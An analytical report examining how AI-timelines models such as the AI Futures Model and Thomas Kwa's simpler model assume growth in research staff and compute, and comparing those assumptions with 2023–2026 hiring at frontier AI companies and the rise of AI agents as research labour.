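The last factor is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies the pace of experiments by the average taste of the company's researchers, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This average does not depend on headcount, so a company that doubled its staff with equally talented people would do more coding but choose its experiments no better. A real company might well have to lower its hiring standards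 to grow that fast, which the model leaves out because it assumes a fixed distribution of talent.

The product of taste and experiments replaces L^λ in the idea-production equation. Rising software efficiency increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more coding tasks.

### How much slower hiring changed the forecast

The developers expect growth in research inputs to slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. They say labour grows more slowly in the new path than in AI 2027's model. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project added that the model's growth rates for labour and compute both fall over time.

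Slower growth in later years pushes the latest dates in the forecast further out. If an automated coder needs ten times more effective compute than expected, it arrives one year later when effective compute is growing tenfold a year, just over two years later at threefold a year, and almost six years later at 1.5-fold. With the December settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the median date for an automated coder was late 2030, but the 90th percentile was 2062.

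To estimate how much of the change from their earlier forecast came from the new inputs, the developers compared the two models on the "superhuman coder" milestone from AI 2027, with every parameter set to Lifland's median. The old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031, about five years later. Slower growth in compute and human labour together accounts for roughly one of those years.

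Another year comes from new parameter estimates, mostly about the time horizon of AI systems. Time horizon is METR's measure of the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. About two years come from modelling a smaller AI boost to research before AI can do all the coding, partly because the old model had wrongly left out diminishing returns. The remaining year comes from adding experiment compute as an input to software progress, which previously depended only on labour.

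The developers do not divide the one-year effect between compute and labour, but compute probably accounts for most of it. Both inputs have exponents below 1, but compute has the higher exponent and usually grows faster. When a reader noticed that takeoff takes longer in the model if it starts later, a developer guessed that this was because compute would be growing more slowly by then. He also mentioned human labour, but thought it mattered less.

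A reader also objected to adjusting the trend for slowing inputs at all. The reader argued that semiconductor progress fit a straight line better when plotted against time than against revenue and investment, so a forecaster in 1990 would have done better to extend the line. The reply was that if a collapse in investment would end the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. This seems right in principle. Semiconductor investment grew fairly steadily for decades, so the record offers little evidence of what a sharp slowdown would have done. For the next two or three years, though, extending the line and modelling the inputs should give similar forecasts.

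### Kwa's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler model at METR in which the number of people doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year.

Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model but cut the number of parameters from 33 to 8. One of his complaints about the larger model was that a single parameter could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Kwa left time horizons out and worked directly with software efficiency:

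dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

This equation adds one variable to the two-input equation, f, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the rest. If f is 0.5, the same staff cover half as many tasks, so each task gets twice as many people. If f is 0.9, each gets ten times as many. Kwa assumes that AI does the automated tasks so much faster than people that those tasks never hold up the work.

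Automation depends on effective compute, C·S, through an S-shaped curve:

f = σ(v · (ln(C·S) − ln E))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation responds to better AI. A little algebra turns this into a more convenient form:

1/(1−f) = 1 + (C·S/E)^v

If 1/v is 3, for example, effective compute has to grow 20-fold to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent, and nearly a millionfold to raise it from 50 to 99 percent.

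Automation in this model approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so some work always remains for people and headcount still affects research output. With a labour exponent of 0.21, doubling the staff raises output by about 16 percent, whether AI does a quarter of the tasks or 99 percent. In Davidson's formula, by contrast, hiring has no effect once AI does everything.

Kwa's settings were:

| Quantity | Value |
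|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the two exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| People, L | Doubling every year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Compute, C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then yearly growth falling from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

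Kwa calls the values "basically educated guesses" drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the project and warned that his views on the parameters could change. The compute path has some outside support, since it agrees with Epoch AI's estimates for the next few years and roughly follows the AI Futures Model after 2030. He offers no comparable support for the labour path's annual doubling or the 10 percent that follows it.

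Each simulation draws every uncertain parameter from its range. Kwa gives the date when the median simulation passes 99 percent automation of AI research and development as both "mid-2032" and "late 2032". Most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

Kwa tested which guesses mattered by varying one parameter at a time and recalculating the median date of 99 percent automation. The difficulty exponent and the slowness of automation delayed that date the most, but a difficulty exponent of 0.9 gives a date of only 2034, and the date doesn't reach 2036 unless the slowness of automation exceeds 3.6. The other parameters, including labour's share of the exponents, had modest effects.

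Kwa explains that changing labour's share has little effect on total progress because both inputs grow quickly, compute along its preset path and labour through automation. But this tests only the exponent that sets labour's share. His list gives no range for the hiring path, so it doesn't show what would happen if companies kept doubling their staff after 2029, or stopped earlier.

### What the 2029 break is worth

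If growth in Kwa's path slows in January 2029, the workforce doubles each year for three years from January 2026, an eightfold increase. It then grows 10 percent a year for six years, a further 1.77-fold increase, and by January 2035 is about 14 times its original size. If it doubled every year until then, it would be 512 times its original size.

Multiplying the midpoints of Kwa's ranges for labour's share of the exponents (0.235) and for the sum of the exponents (0.9) gives a labour exponent of about 0.21. The last column of the table raises the gap between the paths to that power to compare research output at each date, assuming automation, software and compute are the same on both paths.

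| January | Kwa's path (2026 = 1) | Unbroken doubling | Gap in people | Gap in research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8 | 8 | none | none |
| 2030 | 8.8 | 16 | 1.8-fold | 1.13-fold |
| 2032 | 10.6 | 64 | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2035 | 14.2 | 512 | 36-fold | 2.1-fold |

A 36-fold difference in people becomes a 2.1-fold difference in research output. The difference in output would be 1.4-fold at the lowest labour exponent that Kwa's ranges allow, about 0.1, and 3.5-fold at the highest, 0.35. If people were the only input and the exponent were 1, output would also differ 36-fold.

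The AI Futures Model produces a similar result. Its exponent of 0.5 reduces the 36-fold gap to a sixfold gap in adjusted coding labour. If labour and compute again have equal weight at the point of comparison, the company with more coders completes experiments about 2.3 times as fast.

Hiring matters so little in Kwa's model mainly because computing power grows so much. In his path, compute grows roughly 1,000-fold between January 2026 and January 2035. With an exponent of 0.69, that alone raises research output about 120-fold, while the 14-fold growth in people raises it 1.7-fold. If automation meanwhile rises from 37.5 percent, the middle of Kwa's starting range, to 99 percent, each remaining task gets about 62 times as many people, which raises output another 2.4-fold. Together the three effects raise output nearly 500-fold, which is within the range of his simulations. If headcount kept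 doubling without a break, its growth would raise output 3.7-fold instead of 1.7-fold, still far less than compute does.

Holding automation fixed leaves out some indirect effects. More people improve software faster, so AI takes over tasks sooner, leaving still more people for the remaining tasks. But faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. A rough year-by-year calculation with Kwa's equations, using middle values for every parameter, includes both effects. It puts 99 percent automation in early 2033 with the 2029 break and three or four months earlier without it. The difference is small because, in that calculation, AI has already automated almost nine-tenths of the tasks by the time of the break.

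How abruptly hiring slows also has little effect on research output. If hiring slowed in stages, with growth of 50 percent a year for two years, 25 percent for two and 10 percent for two, the workforce in 2035 would be 34 times its 2026 size. That is more than twice as large as on Kwa's path, but research output would be only about 20 percent higher.

Some slowdown is hard to avoid. If frontier companies had 5,000 researchers in January 2026, they would have 40,000 in 2029 and about 71,000 in 2035 on Kwa's path. Unbroken doubling would require 2.6 million by 2035, more than all the software developers in the United States. The 10 percent growth rate after 2029 is more debatable. It is about half the recent growth rate of computer-science authors on arXiv and close to the 14 percent implied by AI 2027's earlier rule. A company rich enough to double its staff for three more years could presumably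 keep growing faster than 10 percent for some time afterwards.

If headcount kept doubling, the equation would also become less reliable, because it assumes that people and compute can always replace each other. Kwa defends this assumption on the grounds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. In simulations that reach 99 percent automation around 2035, each human or AI coder has about as much compute as today. Another 36-fold increase in people would leave each coder with about a thirty-sixth as much. If coders need compute to test their work, the extra people would add even less than the table suggests.

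The claim that future hiring barely matters depends far more on the labour exponent than on the hiring path. An exponent of 0.75 would reverse it, because the 36-fold gap in people would become a 15-fold gap in research output. Kwa's low exponent is an educated guess, like the other figures, and the historical data are not enough to determine how easily compute can replace researchers.

Kwa writes that for AI progress to "hit a wall", growth in compute and human labour would have to slow around 2030, there would have to be no breakthroughs in AI architecture, and researchers would have to find no new ways to turn resources into better performance. His own simulations already include a severe hiring slowdown in 2029 and a milder slowdown in compute, and most still pass 99 percent automation by the mid-2030s, so a shortage of recruits alone does not stop progress in his model.

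### What the 2026 updates changed

The developers of the AI Futures Model revised their forecasts twice in 2026, but neither revision reports a new labour path.

The first, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), appeared in April and brought the dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The developers switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon data and added recently tested AI systems. They also lowered their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

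Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, after the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change did not involve research inputs, and none of the few minor changes listed in the update concerns hiring. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved by well over a year in three months, while the headcount path apparently stayed the same.

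Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published the second revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August 2026. Halstead writes that the input time series are "somewhat rough" and "haven't been updated since last December", so the August model still used the labour path of December 2025. He also now expects more capital spending on AI than he did in December, which would mean faster growth in compute, but he does not say whether he expects more hiring. AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by early October.

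Before the August revision, the developers estimated the difficulty of reaching an automated coder from time horizons alone. The revision added one method based on the leading AI company's revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The developers now give uplift the most weight.

In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

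This calculation does not include headcount, so a hiring freeze would not change the date. It assumes that the causes of recent improvement, including growth in staff and compute, will keep driving it at the same rate. The full model does adjust for changes in human labour and compute, but the developers report that it gives similar results. This is consistent with hiring having little influence before the late 2020s, although they do not test that separately.

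Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, revenue and uplift. This agreement is some reassurance about the three estimates of how capable an automated coder must be, but it isn't evidence for the labour path, because the full model uses the same path with all three.

In August, the developers also corrected how the model related time horizons to effective compute. For simplicity, it had assumed that current progress was what people would have achieved without AI, but the developers think AI now speeds up research noticeably. The old assumption made the model underestimate how fast effective compute was growing, and so how much of it each gain in time horizon required. By itself, that error would have made the forecast date for the automated coder too early.

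This kind of error will matter more as AI does more of the work. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Headcount paths leave out agent labour, so Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model estimate it separately, using the share of tasks that AI can do.

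## What frontier companies hired, 2023 to 2026, against what was assumed

Kwa assumes the research workforce doubles during 2026. Payroll figures for one frontier company, Anthropic, now cover nine months of that year. Because they include all employees, not just those who do AI research, checking his assumption requires measuring total headcount growth and then estimating how much of it was in research.

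### Headcount at each company

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late in the year, according to The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770 late in the year. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275.

OpenAI had grown much more slowly before early 2023. Its staff grew by an average of about 1.4x a year, from 52 in 2016 to 375 in early 2023. The 2016 figure, recorded by Epoch AI, comes from a tax form that counts everyone OpenAI's nonprofit employed at any time that year.

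The best figures for later years come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, ahead of selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its numbers are more trustworthy than most press estimates. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic reported a workforce of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

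Revenue figures from the same filing imply that Anthropic had between 1,900 and 2,000 employees in September 2025. Its revenue per employee for the twelve months to that date was $1.4 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and its total revenue for those months was about $2.7 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, up 1,206 percent from a year earlier, so the same months of 2025 brought in about $2.5 billion. The last quarter of 2024 adds about $0.2 billion, because Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times as high.

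This calculation works only if Anthropic divides revenue by headcount at the end of the period, not by average headcount, and it appears to do so. For the latest twelve months it reported $6.6 million per employee, which implies revenue of $35 billion if it divided by the 5,300 employees it had at the end. That is consistent with $33 billion in nine months plus about $2 billion in the quarter before. Dividing by an average headcount of, say, 3,500 would imply only $23 billion, less than the revenue from the nine months alone.

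| Company | Date | Employees | Growth factor since the previous count, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2023 | 85 | – |
| | December 2023 | 300 | 3.5 |
| | December 2024 | 940 | 3.1 |
| | September 2025 | about 1,940 (estimate) | 2.6 |
| | September 2026 | 5,300 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | – |
| | November 2023 | 770 | 2.6 |
| | Early 2025 | about 3,000 | about 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Autumn 2025 | about 6,700 | 1.4 (trend over several years) |
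| Cohere | January 2023 | 150 | – |
| | Late 2023 | 275 | 1.8 |

The table leaves out one press count for Anthropic because it seems to have been out of date when it appeared. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), a chart of the company's leaders last updated on May 18, lists around 3,000 employees. With steady growth between the two September counts, the company would have reached 3,000 in early March and about 3,600 by May 18. Epoch AI warns that staff counts in the press may be months older than the reports they appear in.

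A lag of that size can distort estimates of growth. When staff figures are missing, Epoch AI assumes that a company has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. A forecaster who did something similar in May, using 1,940 employees for September 2025 and 3,000 for mid-May 2026, would have estimated growth at 2x a year, the same as Kwa's rate. That would have put Anthropic at about 3,900 employees at the end of September, when it actually had 5,300.

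The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis from autumn 2025, gives the company about 7,400 employees. That estimate relies mostly on market-research firms such as PitchBook and RocketReach, which do not always explain how they count. Epoch AI had just published its own figures, drawn from company statements and the press, in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). The trend in those figures implies about 2,900 employees in autumn 2025 and does not reach 7,400 until 2027.

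The lower figure is more believable. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees early that year, so it would have had to more than double in a few months to reach 7,400, and Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, has cautioned against the higher counts. The two sources' growth estimates are much closer, at 2x a year from the market-research data and 1.7x from Epoch AI's. A method that always counts two and a half times too many people still gets the growth rate right, and most timelines models need only that rate.

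The dates of the counts cause more problems. Some sources give only a year, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* assigns those figures to July 1. Choosing a different date can change an estimated growth factor by 0.4, which is the difference between a doubling and 60 percent growth.

Half the data points behind Google DeepMind's factor of 1.4 come from a single source. The company also absorbed Google Brain, another Google research group, and Epoch AI counts the merged division from then on. Any series that spans the merger includes a jump that didn't come from hiring, so the true rate may be below 1.4. Meta's AI division, xAI and DeepSeek have too few published counts to support a trend.

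### Whether growth is slowing

Only Anthropic has enough dated counts to answer this. Its growth factor fell from 3.5 in 2023 to 3.1 in 2024 and 2.6 in the first nine months of 2025, then stayed about the same. The last two factors depend on the estimate for September 2025, and rounding in the revenue figures could move either by about 0.1, so it is unclear whether growth was still slowing or had begun to pick up.

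Anthropic gained about 215 employees in 2023, 640 in 2024 and nearly 3,400 in the year to September 2026. If it had kept adding 640 a year, its growth factor would have dropped to 1.7 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. Anthropic had to increase net hiring fivefold to keep the factor near 2.7.

According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to about 800 in the first seven or eight months of the year. He said it had then deliberately slowed its hiring and had reached 900 to 950 people by November. This is the closest thing to a documented hiring plan with a known outcome, although Amodei described an intention to slow hiring, not a numerical target. The company's growth factor fell in the following months, but it added about 1,000 people in the first nine months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The restraint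 therefore either ended quickly or applied only to the percentage growth rate.

Lack of money does not explain the lower factor. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while its headcount grew 5.6-fold, so it could presumably have paid for many more people than it hired.

Payroll spending would have overstated the growth in hiring. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were 486 percent higher than a year earlier, a nearly sixfold rise, while headcount grew about 2.7-fold. The average cost per employee therefore more than doubled. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in expenses, and cash pay for $510 million. A model that measured research labour by spending on staff would have shown a log growth rate of about 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the number of people.

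Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown faster than its workforce. It spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Annual spending per employee rose from about $1.4 million to $7.5 million. Much of the computing power serves customers, so the amount available to each researcher for experiments probably grew less.

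### What the job postings add

Headcount doesn't show what the new employees do. The best public clue is still Denain and Hutcheson's count of open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 7 percent of openings at OpenAI and 12 percent at Anthropic, while sales made up close to 30 percent at both.

Many of these sales jobs are technical. Both companies advertised for engineers who help customers fit AI into their businesses, and within a year the share of openings for such work rose from 5 to 11 percent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. A forecaster who estimated research staff by counting engineers would therefore include a growing number of people who do no research.

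Research openings were also few in absolute terms. OpenAI's 21 roles connected with designing its own chips made up 3 percent of its listings, so it had roughly 700 listings in all and about 50 in research. The research category probably excludes some people who should count as research staff in a timelines model. OpenAI's chip engineers and the people Anthropic was hiring to build training environments for its models may well contribute to AI progress, however their jobs are categorized.

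Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A snapshot of listings also gives more weight to jobs that take longer to fill. If a company posts ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month, and takes six months to fill a research job but two to fill a sales job, it will have 60 research listings and 20 sales listings at any moment. Research would then make up three-quarters of its listings but only half of its hiring.

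If research jobs take longer to fill, the true research share of hires is even lower than the listings suggest. But companies also recruit well-known researchers directly, without advertising, which would make the listings understate that share. The net effect is unknown.

Other counts of sales jobs are broadly similar, and the differences seem to come from how people sort the jobs. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, whose author had an AI system classify listings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, puts sales and related roles at about 40 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous website that collected listings in May, lists 195 such roles at OpenAI, or 29 percent. That implies about 670 listings in total, so the number of openings and the sales share had both changed little since March. This is weak evidence,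 because the website gives few details of its methods.

Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, last updated on November 25, 2026. Unlike snapshots, daily records let researchers measure how long each kind of job stays open and correct for it. They still don't show whether the company filled a job or cancelled it.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind needs hardly any salespeople of its own, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. The anonymous website classifies 39 percent of DeepMind's openings as research or safety. DeepMind's headcount growth is therefore probably a closer guide to growth in research staff than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and it is also by far the slowest of the three.

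Differences in what companies outsource may also inflate xAI's headcount relative to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who label or produce training data, work that the other three companies tend to outsource or to recruit for less publicly.

### From headcount to research staff

Anthropic's headcount grew 2.7x a year, but its research staff grew more slowly than that if researchers made up a smaller share of net hires than of existing staff.

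Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its employees do research, so this example assumes that half of the 940 employees at the end of 2024, or 470 people, did. Over the next 21 months the company added 4,360 employees. The table shows the results for different research shares among those additions, after allowing for departures.

| Research share of added employees | Research staff, September 2026 | Research share of the company | Growth factor of research staff, per year |
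|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 990 | 19% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1,560 | 29% | 2.0 |
| 35% | 2,000 | 38% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2,650 | 50% | 2.7 |

The first row uses the research share of Anthropic's job listings in March 2026. If actual hiring had the same share, research staff grew by half each year while total headcount nearly tripled each year. Over the 21 months, research staff would have grown 2.1-fold and headcount 5.6-fold.

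For research staff to double every year, a quarter of the added employees had to be researchers, which is half the assumed starting share. The ratio is about the same for other starting shares. If 40 percent of the staff did research in 2024, about 20 percent of the added employees had to be researchers, and if 60 percent did, about 31 percent. So Anthropic met Kwa's rate if the share of researchers among its added employees was at least about half the share among its 2024 staff.

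Anthropic's research staff seems to have grown by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3, so a doubling is possible but towards the top of the range. Research made up 12 percent of the job listings, which suggests less than a doubling. But that category leaves out some engineers who work on research, and the listings come from a single month near the end of a boom in sales hiring. Sales roles were 17 percent of Anthropic's openings in 2025, so research may have had a larger share that year.

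The example also bears on Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant research share. That assumption may have been harmless for most of the period they studied, which ends in 2024, but extending their series to 2026 without adjusting the share would count growth in sales teams as growth in research.

### How the assumptions compare with hiring

| Source | Assumed growth factor per year | Who it covers | Recorded growth per year | Do the populations match? |
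|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, 2026 to 2028 | 2 | People doing AI research | 2.7 for all Anthropic staff, year to September 2026 | No |
| *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Anthropic | 2.4, or 3 on Epoch AI's data | All employees | 2.7, same period | Yes |
| Davidson | 1.22, rising to 1.28 | AI software researchers worldwide | 1.19 for computer-science authors on arXiv, 2021 to 2025 | Partly |

The fairest test is the forecast for Anthropic in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, because the prediction and the outcome both count all employees. The forecast started from 2,300 people in autumn 2025 and assumed growth of 2.4x a year, which gives about 5,500 a year later, 4 percent more than the company actually had. This accuracy was partly luck, because the starting figure was nearly a fifth too high and the growth rate was too low, and the two errors almost cancelled.

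The alternative forecast, built on Epoch AI's data and growth of 3x a year, did worse. It implies about 6,100 employees in September 2026, 16 percent too many, even though it started from a more accurate count. The two versions forecast 11,000 and 14,000 employees for July 2027. If Anthropic keeps growing as it has since the end of 2024, it will have about 11,100 by then.

The doubling Kwa assumed for 2026 is slower than the growth of Anthropic's headcount and probably close to, or a little faster than, the growth of its research staff. But Anthropic has grown fastest of the three large companies, so comparing against it alone makes any assumption of rapid growth look more accurate. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has a comparable count for autumn 2026. If both continued their earlier trends, the three companies' combined headcount grew by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 over the year. Their combined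 research staff probably grew by less, because the research share was falling at two of them. On this evidence, a doubling in 2026 was somewhat too fast for frontier companies as a group.

An error of this size would hardly affect Kwa's forecast. If the workforce grew 1.5x in one year instead of 2x, research output would be about 6 percent lower, assuming the middle of his range for the labour exponent.

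The AI Futures Model is harder to score because its labour path describes a single company, the one running the leading project, and the result depends on which company that is. DeepMind's headcount had been growing 1.4x a year and Anthropic's 2.7x. The number of people in the leading project could also change without any hiring if another company took the lead. And a company can grow by recruiting from its rivals, which speeds up its own research without adding researchers to the field.

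Davidson's rates are much lower, but rapid hiring at frontier companies does not contradict them, because he was projecting the number of researchers worldwide. Suppose the world had 300,000 AI researchers, 15,000 of them at frontier companies. If those companies grew 1.8x in a year and everyone else grew 1.2x, the total would grow only 1.23x, within Davidson's range. The arXiv author counts cover a population closer to his, but they have the usual weaknesses of author counts. We cannot use frontier company payrolls to test the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 2 percent a year, because most people on those payrolls are outside the occupation it covers.

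Frontier hiring was also consistent with the 2025 argument that the AI workforce must double every one to three years to sustain progress, since headcount grew at least that fast. But the lower limit of that range, 26 percent growth a year, is low enough that even DeepMind exceeded it.

### What OpenAI's budget implies for later years

Kwa's path drops to 10 percent growth after 2029, and none of these comparisons tests that drop. OpenAI's financial projections offer a little evidence about it. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* describes a set from autumn 2025 in which the company expected to spend around $40 billion on research in 2030, excluding computing power, apparently most of it on pay.

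Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026, including stock, came to roughly $1.9 million a year per employee. At that rate, the $40 billion budget would pay for about 21,000 researchers. If half of OpenAI's 3,000 or so employees did research in 2025, its research staff would grow from 1,500 to 21,000 in five years, a 14-fold increase, or 1.7x a year. If each researcher cost $1 million a year instead, the budget would cover 40,000 people, and growth would average 1.9x a year.

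Kwa's path rises about ninefold from January 2026 to the middle of 2030, close to the elevenfold rise that growth of 1.7x a year would give. But OpenAI's budget does not show whether hiring would stop abruptly in 2029 or slow gradually.

The budget is much harder to reconcile with a simple continuation of OpenAI's past growth. Extending the market-research trend of 2x a year gives the company 210,000 employees in July 2030, nearly as many as Microsoft had in 2025. Extending Epoch AI's data at 1.7x a year gives 37,000. A research staff of around 20,000 would be about half of the smaller workforce and a tenth of the larger one.

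## AI agents as research labour in 2026 and the forecast of human headcount

Forecasters used to treat the number of researchers as a rough measure of research labour, because people did almost all the work. This measure became unreliable in 2026, when frontier companies handed much of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Even if OpenAI employs about 21,000 researchers in 2030, its research labour will also depend on how many agents they run and what those agents can do.

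### What the companies measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher at the company used more than $600 worth of agent services a day, valued at the prices outside developers pay. The 90th percentile was above $7,000, and together these figures imply an average of at least about $940. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time until June, but was about three times as long by August.

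Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this use, at the same prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. The estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which estimate separate growth rates before and after some date, so the monthly doubling describes only a recent period. In the chart that the software developer Willison (2026) describes, the median levelled off at around $150 to $165 in June and July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to run, part of the jump reflects its price rather than extra work.

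Growth at this pace cannot last long. If the median doubled every month for a year, it would rise from $600 to about $2.5 million a day, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's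 role in building AI surging?*, none of it had reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the index depends on how well those records show who did what, and the models may favour Claude. A kind of work that moves from just below AL4 to just above it also adds its full weight to the 26 percent, even if the people involved save only a little more time than before, so the rise since February probably exaggerates how abruptly the work changed.

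Counts of agents are even harder to interpret. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they ran round the clock, they would supply 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day, or roughly 18 for each of about 5,000 employees. OpenAI's figure is 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in its research organisation. The companies presumably count differently, for example in whether they include the time an agent spends waiting for an experiment to finish.

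OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome and doesn't measure how long the interventions took. If a six-hour task needs half an hour of steering, a person could complete twelve such tasks in the time one used to take, but only two if each needs three hours.

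### When the number of people still matters

These measurements support two opposite readings. Agents may supply so much labour that human headcount becomes a minor input, and a poor hiring forecast would then do little harm. Alternatively, the number of people available for work that agents cannot do may still limit progress.

A short calculation shows when each reading holds. Suppose a company has H human workdays and A agent workdays available each day. Agents can do a share f of the work, people can do any of it, and every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If an agent workday is worth as much as a human one, the total work done is:

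Y = min(H + A, H/(1−f))

The first term applies when agents are scarce and everyone is busy. The second applies when agents have done all they can and wait for people to do the rest, as in Kwa's equation. The table starts with 100 people and adds ten without adding agents.

| Share of work agents can do | Agent workdays per human workday | Work done, in workdays | Gain from 10% more people |
|---|---|---|---|
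| 26% | 3.1 | 135 | 10% |
| 50% | 3.1 | 200 | 10% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 410 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 31 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100% | 31 | 3,200 | 0.3% |

At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, people are the bottleneck as long as agents can do less than 76 percent of the work. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent would be far below that threshold, and the true share may be even lower because people supervise AL4 work. But some agent runs fail or repeat earlier work. If an agent workday is worth only a fifth of a human one, the threshold falls to 38 percent.

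Adding more agents without making them more capable makes people scarcer, as the two rows for 90 percent show. Fast growth in agent spending is therefore poor evidence that headcount no longer matters. Agents' ability to work without help is better evidence.

Assuming fixed proportions overstates the bottleneck. A team with plenty of agents can run more experiments and spend less time choosing each one, so agent work can partly replace scarce human judgement. Real companies probably fall between the two terms of the formula.

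The effect of a headcount forecasting error on progress also depends on the labour exponent. Suppose a company ends up with twice as many researchers as forecast but the same number of agents, at OpenAI's ratio. Its research labour is then double the forecast if people are the bottleneck, and 24 percent above it if agents are scarce. With a labour exponent of 0.21, the middle of Kwa's ranges, research output is 16 percent above forecast in the first case and 5 percent in the second. With an exponent of 0.75, it is 68 percent and 18 percent above. A forecaster who thinks experiment compute drives most progress can therefore tolerate a bad headcount forecast in both cases.

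### Evidence from inside the companies

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the total time saved. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text agents produce, so people apparently still do most of the planning. The company expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

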